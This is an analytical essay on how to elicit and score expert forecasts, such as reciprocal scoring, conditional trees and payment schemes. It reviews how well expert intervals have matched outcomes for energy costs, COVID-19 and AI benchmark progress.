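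The experiment shows that predicting a good panel's forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting the outcome. All the outcomes were less than a month away, so the results don't establish that the panel will be right about 2050.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American Covid deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both ranked a package of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top. Despite this agreement, their combined forecasts of total deaths were too low. Assuming no new policy, their combined median was about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

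### Does it only reward predicting the consensus?

Suppose an expert expects a benchmark score of 70 because she knows about a new training method, but thinks the other group will say 45 because they haven't heard of it. Reciprocal scoring pays her most for saying 45, so the organiser gets a forecast that leaves out the knowledge that made her worth recruiting.

Karger and colleagues reply that large teams should share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the method, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who knows about the method should therefore expect the other team to know about it too, and use it in her own forecast. The researchers also argue that assuming the others are biased is a poor bet when they have strong records.

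The reply is convincing for public information and proven forecasters, but much weaker for AI experts with no track record. If the training method is a company secret, all 50 people may miss it. If the whole field is too optimistic, both groups will be too optimistic as well and still earn full payment. In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who responded admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

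An organiser can avoid losing the expert's real view by asking her for two numbers. She gets a flat fee for her own forecast and a bonus for predicting the other group's median. If she says 70 and 45, the organiser knows she disagrees with her colleagues and can ask why.

Reciprocal scoring can also be adapted to fields with rival camps. Karger and colleagues describe work in which Scoblic and others identify four schools of thought on China and ask forecasters to predict what each would say. An AI organiser could do the same with experts who are worried about extinction and those who aren't. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring more widely, to judge how informative a question is, how insightful an explanation is, or how much a policy would reduce a risk.

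### Questions that a later panel settles

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress also relies on the panel's opinion, but its opinion in 2030, after five more years of evidence. This is an advantage over reciprocal scoring for an expert who thinks her colleagues are wrong today but expects events to change their minds, because she can earn a reward for forecasting that change.

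She still has to wait until 2030, and by then some panelists will have left and others may have joined. A voter may also stand to gain or lose money depending on the result. On a panel of 12, one vote moves the result by 8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points on a panel of 339. The organiser should decide in advance who will vote and how to replace people who leave. A small panel should use separate voters whose own forecasts are not being scored.

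### Finding near-term questions that matter

An organiser can look for earlier events that would change a distant forecast, instead of paying for the forecast itself. For *Conditional Trees*, a study by FRI, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers first asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability, usually one event each for around 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows the probability of extinction given which of the events happen.

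McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions and measured how informative some of them were. A question is informative if its answer would change the long-term forecast a lot and both answers are reasonably likely. They calculated how far each answer would move the forecast, weighted these changes by the probability of each answer, and divided by the largest possible value. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the long-term outcome that the question should resolve. The table shows three invented events for an expert who gives some catastrophe a 2% chance.

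| Event | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 10.8% |
| B | 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 1.3% |
| C | 50% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Event B would alarm her far more than event A, but it will almost certainly not happen, so she should expect to learn little from watching for it. The outcome of event C is uncertain but hardly matters.

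Eight superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average, rated questions from the interviews and popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions whose answers will be known by about 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The best question for 2030, which resolved 3.55% of the uncertainty, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the internet. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, resolved 0.28%.

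The factor of nine depends heavily on one superforecaster, whose rating of 25% accounts for nearly all of that 3.55% average. The same person had given the question only 1.8% two months earlier. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most of them had passed a screening for informativeness, while the researchers picked the platform questions mainly for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms don't try to find questions of this kind.

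Even a perfect measurement would only show how much forecasters expect to change their minds. Nobody knows yet whether they will, or whether the events are linked to extinction. The researchers suggest asking the forecasters again after the 2030 questions resolve.

Near-term questions may also do little to reduce worried experts' uncertainty. Eleven experts, who put the risk at 17% on average, rated random subsets of the questions. By their ratings, questions about 2030 reduced the uncertainty by 0.6% on average, and those about 2050 to 2070 by 5.9%. An organiser may therefore have to choose between questions that resolve soon and questions that matter to these experts.

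The method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future and think language models could do some of the work.

### Flat fees and prizes

A flat fee pays experts for their time and works for any question, but someone who rushes earns as much as someone who doesn't. In LEAP's first three surveys, the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Murphy and colleagues note that many earlier AI surveys paid people regardless of accuracy. LEAP pays for participation and also bases rewards on proper scores for questions that resolve soon enough. It also gives prizes for rationales, which can reward careful work even on questions that won't resolve for decades.

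Small accuracy prizes can have an effect. In Karger and colleagues' experiment, everyone got $5, and five prizes of $100 were shared among 423 people, an average of $1.18 per person. Another group had the same prizes awarded by lottery, so the improvement came from tying the prizes to accuracy. But the participants were online survey workers, and a small bonus may not motivate a highly paid AI researcher.

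Prizes for the top few forecasters can encourage gambling. Suppose 100 experts forecast one benchmark score, all with the same bell curve and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the lowest interval score wins. An honest 90% interval is 33 points wide and has an expected score of 41. An expert who gives an interval 2 points wide has a worse expected score, 142. But if the other 99 are honest, she wins whenever the outcome falls in her interval, which happens 8% of the time, compared with about 1% if she were honest too.

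Paying everyone according to their score removes this temptation. For example, an organiser could pay $100 minus 50 cents for each point of the average interval score. The invented benchmark expert would get $39 for her original intervals and $64 for the wider ones. The organiser should set the amounts so that payments rarely reach zero, because an expert who can't lose any more money has no reason to avoid bigger misses.

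Luck matters less when the bonus covers many questions. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, telling reliably accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes around 100 questions. At LEAP's pace of five or six a month, just asking that many would take about a year and a half. Even then, the organiser would know only who forecasts the near future well, not whether those people hold particular views about the long run.

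### Checks that need no outcome

An organiser can catch some mistakes the day a forecast is submitted, such as a 25th percentile that is above the 50th. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of their 1,479 original participants for giving percentiles that were out of order or identical on at least two questions. An online form can catch these mistakes immediately and ask the expert to correct them.

Answers for different dates also have to be consistent. The chance that AGI arrives by 2040 can't be lower than the chance that it arrives by 2030. A record such as the best FrontierMath score can't fall, so no percentile should fall from one date to the next. Private investment can fall, so an expert may intend a lower percentile for a later year, but it is worth asking them about it.

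Conditional forecasts also need to be checked against the expert's overall forecast. If an expert gives an event a 5% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, her overall probability of extinction must be at least 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, so it can't be 0.25%. Many people at first gave inconsistent answers like this in McCaslin and colleagues' survey, which asked them to revise their answers.

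Asking the same question twice shows how stable an answer is. The eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes two months later. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two rounds was only 0.03 for the informativeness ratings and 0.37 for the probabilities of the events. The extra time, news or changes in the wording of some questions probably caused some of this instability. For the later questions, the correlation between the informativeness ratings was 0.99, but one person's very high rating of one question in both rounds may explain much of that. For a cleaner test, an organiser should repeat a few questions word for word after a week or two, allow the same time and ask about any large changes.

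The organiser can also give the same questions to two panels that have no contact. If their medians are 30 and 70, at least one panel is far off, or they understood the question differently. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the panels are right, because both may have read the same papers or made the same mistake. In the Covid study, teams earned more by matching each other, so an organiser who wants to use agreement as evidence shouldn't pay experts for agreeing.

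## How expert intervals have fared outside AI

Researchers can tell whether an expert's intervals are wide enough only by comparing them with outcomes, although consistency checks can catch a careless forecast. Cooke's studies mostly scored experts on test questions written by the organisers. In a few fields, researchers have also checked the forecasts that people actually wanted. Energy technology is the closest comparison with AI, because its experts also forecast how quickly a technology will improve.

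### Energy costs and simple trends

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made up to ten years ahead, with the actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what simple models would have forecast from earlier data. Some models used Wright's law, which assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and others used Moore's law, which assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. If costs fall 20% per doubling and cumulative production doubles every three years, both laws give a fall of about 7% a year. Their forecasts diverge only when the growth rate of cumulative production changes.

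The models' 90% intervals contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts probably did worse partly because their intervals were too narrow. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

Experts and models both gave medians that were too high for five of the six technologies. The researchers attribute this to government policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector, which would have lowered many costs at once. The six outcomes are therefore not independent tests. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, the researchers say their results don't prove that models are better in general. They had few technologies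 to compare, and some of the experts' intervals contained the actual cost.

### The wind experts who were asked twice

Ryan Wiser of Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, led a survey of 163 wind power experts in 2015 and a similar survey of 140 in 2020. Each expert gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the cost of electricity from a typical future project. The 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% interval.

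Crandall (2016) reported in *Survey predicts lower wind energy costs* that the first panel expected wind energy costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050. The 2030 forecast works out at about 2% a year. Between 2014 and 2019, onshore costs fell by 28% to 36%, or 6% to 9% a year, and offshore costs fell by 28% to 49%. Both falls were larger than the vast majority of experts had forecast even for their low-cost case, so a typical expert's intervals contained neither outcome.

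Two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they seem. A calibrated expert would see both costs fall below her 10th percentile 1% of the time if the two were independent, but 10% of the time if they always moved together. Onshore and offshore wind share suppliers and lenders, so the actual probability is somewhere in between. Five years is also early to judge forecasts that run to 2050.

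The experts correctly identified bigger turbines as the most important source of savings but underestimated how fast turbines would grow. They expected the typical North American onshore turbine to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030. By 2019, American turbines had reached 2.5 megawatts, so 44% of the expected growth had happened in 5 of the 16 years. Governments also switched to auctions, which put pressure on developers to cut costs, and interest rates and steel prices fell. The experts had been instructed to ignore such changes, but allowing for them closes only a small part of the gap.

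Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, suggested a social reason to Quartz. He said experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power has already had one. That may be true of experts speaking at a conference, but it explains the wind surveys less well, because they didn't attribute answers to anyone.

Simple extrapolation would also have predicted too small a fall in onshore wind costs. Historically, each doubling of the world's wind capacity had lowered onshore costs by 10% to 20%, but between 2014 and 2019 the fall per doubling was 35% to 46%. The experts' forecasts were in line with past improvements, as Berkeley Lab (2016) noted at the time, and were more optimistic than most other published forecasts. Offshore, extrapolation would probably have done worse than the experts, because some studies had found that costs rose between 2000 and 2014. The experts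 correctly expected offshore costs to fall, though by much less than the actual fall.

The more accurate experts tended to be more optimistic and to leave a wider gap between their low and median cost estimates. Those with a broad view of the onshore industry beat specialists in single components, and a small group the organisers had identified in advance as leading experts did better on offshore costs. It is hard to know how much of this to believe, because optimists will always look skilful after costs have collapsed. The type of organisation an expert worked for made no difference.

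The most worrying result is that the second panel's uncertainty changed so little. In 2020 the experts started from the new, lower costs but expected about the same percentage falls as the first panel had, in the low and high cases as well as the median. According to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, their low-cost case was a fall of 38% to 53% by 2035, depending on the type of wind power. If onshore costs kept falling at their 2014–2019 pace, they would drop by 65% to 76% over that period. The experts had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they gave less than a 10% chance that this onshore pace would continue.

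### Extrapolation needs judgement too

Battery prices for electric trucks show that expert forecasts can be badly wrong and that extrapolating a trend can easily go too far. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts. The curve that best fits them reaches about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market price reached that level in 2024. The paper recommends extrapolation instead, because battery prices have fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production and production has grown by 60% a year.

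Those two trends can't both continue for long. At 60% a year, production doubles about every 18 months, and a 28% fall in price with each doubling would take the price below $1 by 2050. The paper's forecast for 2050 is $27, which requires only four more doublings, so it must include a sharp slowdown in growth at some point. Someone has to judge when that will be, and the close fit to past prices (an *R*² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect) doesn't help them do so.

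Costs don't always fall faster than people expect. For one of the six technologies in Meng and colleagues' study, the forecasts weren't uniformly too high. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, one of the main materials, had become much more expensive. A forecaster who had learned from the previous decade only to expect faster progress would have been surprised by the rise. The more general problem is intervals that are too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021) that reviews of old technology forecasts often find serious overconfidence.

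### The first months of COVID-19

People forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic in April 2020 had a few months of poor data about a new disease, whereas wind experts had decades of cost data. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public for four forecasts about the end of 2020. Everyone gave a best estimate and then a range meant to have a 75% chance of containing the answer.

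| Forecast | Outcome | Experts' median | Experts' coverage | Coverage for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British deaths in 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 36% | 10% |
| British infections in 2020 | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | about 4.6 | 10 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, Britain | about 11.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 20% |

All these figures should have been about 75%. The experts were much too sure, but their intervals contained the outcome three to five times as often as the public's. Members of the public in the top quarter on a numeracy test did only slightly better than the rest, at 10% to 27%, so skill with numbers probably doesn't fully explain the experts' advantage. The experts may have known the early estimates of how deadly the virus was.

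Most experts underestimated deaths and infections in Britain but overestimated how deadly the virus was worldwide. The questions were closely related. The researchers estimated British infections by dividing deaths by the British fatality rate, so the three British outcomes depend on only two numbers. A survey like this tests experts on only a few outcomes, however many people answer it.

Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and asked for quick answers, with the best estimate first, which may have made the ranges narrower. Scientists advising the government might have done better. But other surveys found a similar pattern. According to *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, British health workers in March 2020 underestimated how bad the pandemic would get, though by less than other people did. In a German survey that month, the public's median forecast of deaths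 by the end of the year was passed after 16 days.

Specialists who had more practice with epidemics also struggled. McAndrew and Reich ran weekly surveys of American infectious-disease modellers from February 2020, which they describe in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. In mid-March, 18 modellers forecast the number of reported American cases over the next two weeks:

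| Date | Panel's 80% interval | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 7,061 to 24,180 | 33,404 |
| 29 March | 10,500 to 81,500 | 139,061 |

For 29 March, 15 of the 18 modellers gave a highest value below the actual number. Pooling the panel's intervals hadn't made them wide enough. Yet the panel's 80% interval for American deaths in the whole of 2020 went up to 1.2 million and contained the outcome, 379,705. The modellers may have found it easier to admit uncertainty about the rest of the year than about the following week.

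Experts made the opposite error in an earlier epidemic, the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which turned out less severe than they had predicted. Only 37% of the published forecasts of deaths were within 50% of the actual number, and four of seven "best case" forecasts were too high.

People have done better against models in forecasting epidemics than in forecasting energy. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three studies, one on influenza in the United States and two on COVID-19 in Europe. In all three, people generally forecast cases better than the models chosen for comparison. In the two COVID-19 studies, the combined human forecast of deaths was worse than the combined model forecast, even when counting only self-described experts. A plausible reason is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so models can largely predict them from recent case numbers.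 Future cases depend more on what governments and the public do next, which people can judge from the news.

### Forecasters who get regular feedback

Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters give probabilities for ranges of inflation and growth. They are in a much better position to learn because they regularly see how their forecasts turned out. But Michael Clements found in 2014 that they tend to be overconfident about outcomes a year or more away and underconfident about nearer ones. This fits Lichtendahl and colleagues' mixed results for pooled forecasts from the same survey.

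Feedback on year-ahead forecasts is slow even for people who get it regularly. An economist who forecasts annual growth sees only ten outcomes in ten years. That is too few to tell whether the economist is calibrated or slightly overconfident, just as ten test questions would be.

Knowing that someone will check their forecasts can also make forecasters too cautious. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Mandel and Barnes of more than 3,500 forecasts from real intelligence reports. The analysts were systematically underconfident, possibly because they had to answer for their mistakes. They forecast the probabilities of events, so the study doesn't show how well they would set intervals.

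### Using these results for a new question

Wind costs and COVID-19 cases both compound, so forecasts of them are very sensitive to the rate of change. Reported American cases quadrupled between the two dates in the table, doubling about every 3.4 days. A forecast that assumed a doubling every five days would have been too low by a factor of 2.5 after two weeks. For such quantities, it makes sense for an organiser to ask for an interval for the growth rate as well, and to show the expert what each end of it implies.

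Experts were too pessimistic about wind costs and Ebola deaths and too optimistic about British deaths from COVID-19, and in all three cases the outcomes often fell outside their ranges. It is therefore safer to widen the interval at both ends than to respond to the energy results by shifting every technology forecast towards faster progress. These cases don't show how much to widen it, because they involve few independent outcomes and a different kind of interval each time.

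Past forecast errors, where they exist, are a better guide to the interval's width. Suppose a component costs $100 and its trend points to $60 in five years. The organiser applies the same method to ten earlier periods and finds that the actual cost was within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast in eight of them. That suggests an 80% interval from $40 to $90. An expert who answers $55 to $65 may know something that the trend doesn't reflect, but she is claiming far more precision than the trend forecasts have achieved, and her rationale should explain why.

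A question with no close precedent doesn't have ten earlier periods. One option is to ask experts about a technology's features and use a model to estimate its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* used eleven experts' ratings of how complex each type of geothermal project is and how much it has to be customised for each site. It then used data on older technologies with similar features to estimate how quickly costs should fall. Sievert and colleagues had tested this approach on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, and 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. But they ran the test after the costs were known, and a range can overlap with the actual costs without containing all of them.

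The approach also depends on having older technologies to compare with. A new AI benchmark has many predecessors, so an organiser can use the errors in past forecasts of their scores to set a minimum interval width. For AGI, nobody knows which past technology is similar enough. Intervals based on forecast errors for wind turbines or batteries may be far too narrow, and offshore wind shows that forecasts based on the existing trend can get even the direction wrong.

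## How expert forecasts of AI progress have fared

Some forecasts of AI progress now have known outcomes too. As with wind power, forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred, at least on benchmarks. But there are exceptions in every period, and a few strong models account for many of the surprises, so the resolved questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

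### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on a platform called Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each score and competed for $5,000 per question. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compares their forecasts for the first year with the results:

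| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the upper tails of the forecasts. The other two results were also in the tails, but the forecasters had given them some real probability. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. In log-odds, the forecasters expected it to rise by 0.67, and it rose by 2.61, or 3.9 times as much.

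The 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high if the developers had published a day later. A sensible distribution for a score that can jump like this might have had two peaks, one near the old record and one much higher.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without this limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

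A reader suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. The reader admitted this was hindsight, but a forecaster who had checked even a few such cases would have had good reason to put her 95th percentile above 50%.

Steinhardt suspected that AI researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, whose prediction of a MATH score above 50% for 2025 had surprised him. For the second year he published his own forecasts, and the MATH and MMLU results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. At one point their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods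 would already give 74.2%.

He had estimated separately how much each likely source of improvement would add to the scores. He still forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, but the separate estimates gave him a better basis for his forecasts than a general feeling about the pace of AI. An organiser could easily ask a panel to do the same. Two outcomes near the middle of his distributions are too few to show that he is calibrated.

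### A crowd that looked unbiased

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned a larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved, and Prieto (2023) analysed them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. He calculated the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each outcome fell. If the crowd was calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and he found no significant departure from that.

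The crowd's forecasts looked less well calibrated when Prieto separated them by topic. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and these opposite errors partly cancelled out. Prieto doubts that all of these questions are very informative about AI. Some of those on computing power, for instance, were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

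His test is also lenient, because with 69 questions it would not reject calibration until about a quarter of the outcomes fell below the 10th percentile. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to be below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, outcomes would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. The lower ends of the crowd's ranges therefore seem to have been too high, even though people forecasting AI usually worry about the upper ends.

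### The 2022 tournament

The XPT, the tournament on existential risk, had 169 participants and 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to four AI outcomes:

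| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The first three figures are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the actual scores were at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts and the 91st, 93rd and 80th of the superforecasters', all inside both groups' 90% intervals. Both groups expected too little progress, but they considered the actual benchmark scores plausible, which the Hypermind forecasters had barely done for MATH and MMLU.

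Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

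Over all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants were less accurate than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so the result doesn't show that "no change" is a good forecast for a new benchmark. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to roughly the 84th percentile of the group. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change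 algorithm, but they didn't beat the trend algorithm.

The correlations between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This is weak evidence against a link, because 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly and only some of them were about AI. But neither side in the argument about extinction can yet claim a better forecasting record. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

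### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to forecast that year's AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column gives the actual change in log-odds divided by the forecast change, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than they expected.

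| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual step ÷ forecast step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

They were also nearly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks whose scores aren't percentages. Their median forecast was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13. Within the survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others. This is evidence against the idea that optimists forecast AI better, even though the group as a whole expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

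The experts' reasons help explain their errors. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest a dangerous ability to hack. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise quickly to the maximum, as they had on other benchmarks.

The Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath was much too high. Its 25th percentile for the end of 2025 was 52%, above Epoch AI's figure of 40.7%.

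The largest error in the AI Digest survey was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied partly on figures from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $22 billion from the correct baseline, so the outdated baseline explains less than half of the error. Respondents overestimated public concern, by contrast, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

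*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes very rapid progress, overestimated the pace on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, a pace at which a development predicted to take 12 months takes 16. The estimate depends on the averaging method, and taking the median of the individual predictions instead of averaging over categories gave 84%.

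### LEAP's first outcomes

LEAP's forecasts are the best evidence of how well a panel of AI experts forecasts, but few of them have resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several of the forecasts with the latest results. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the panel.

The panel's clearest miss is on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts had a median of 90% or more. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. If FRI accepts that score under its rules, then because the best score can't fall, the 2030 outcome will be above the medians of more than three quarters of the experts.

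On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts' median forecasts were 14% for the end of 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%, but Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, and the institute's figure is for those from the third quarter of 2025. According to a comment under the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 hard problems in that set, whereas a score of 53% would mean solving eight of 15. Todd's figure may be for another model or a later set. Both scores are more than twice the median for 2026, but only Todd's is above the median for 2030.

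With 15 problems, luck can easily change the record score. Suppose four models each solve 20% of such problems on average, independently. The best of them will score about 31% on a typical set, so an expert who forecasts the skill of a typical leading model will underestimate the record. At the time of the survey, the best models had solved only one problem each. In log-odds, the rise from there to 33% is already 2.4 times the rise that the median expert expected by the end of 2026.

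METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, has been less surprising so far. Todd says that most forecasters expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that a model reached this in April. The early Mythos result was still 18 minutes short of the experts' median of 3.4 hours. With more than seven months left, the final figure looked likely to exceed 3.4 hours, but the size of the gap matters for judging the experts' calibration. A result of 3.6 hours would be ordinary, while 10 hours would probably be far outside most experts' ranges.

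The question about AI-assisted work hours doesn't clearly fit the pattern of slow forecasts, because the panel underestimated the share but overestimated its growth. According to Todd, most people expected a share of 4% at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel expected the share to double from an outdated baseline of 2%. From the revised baseline of 4.1%, it grew by only about 40%. If the panel had expected the share to double from there, its forecast would have been about 8%, which is too high.

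Revenue forecasts were again too low. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

The largest surprise may be in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the proof could take years. If the proof holds up, AI will have done something that the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and Todd gave a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

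### One panelist's intervals

Todd also scored five of his own LEAP forecasts, and says that three outcomes were inside his intervals:

| Question | Todd's median | Latest figure | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32%, then 97% in 2030 | 94% in September 2026 | missed, too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% | missed, too slow |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | over 3 hours in April | on track |
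| AI-assisted work, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | inside, for 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | over $100 billion in July for two of them | inside, but perhaps too high |

He says his 32% forecast was for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The forecast was too low whether it was for 2025 or 2026.

He doesn't give the probability he attached to his intervals, so it's unclear how good this record is. If they run between quartiles, as on most LEAP questions, two or three of five outcomes should fall inside a calibrated forecaster's intervals. If they are 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of five only 8% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent. Two of his three hits could still become misses, because those questions don't resolve until the end of 2026.

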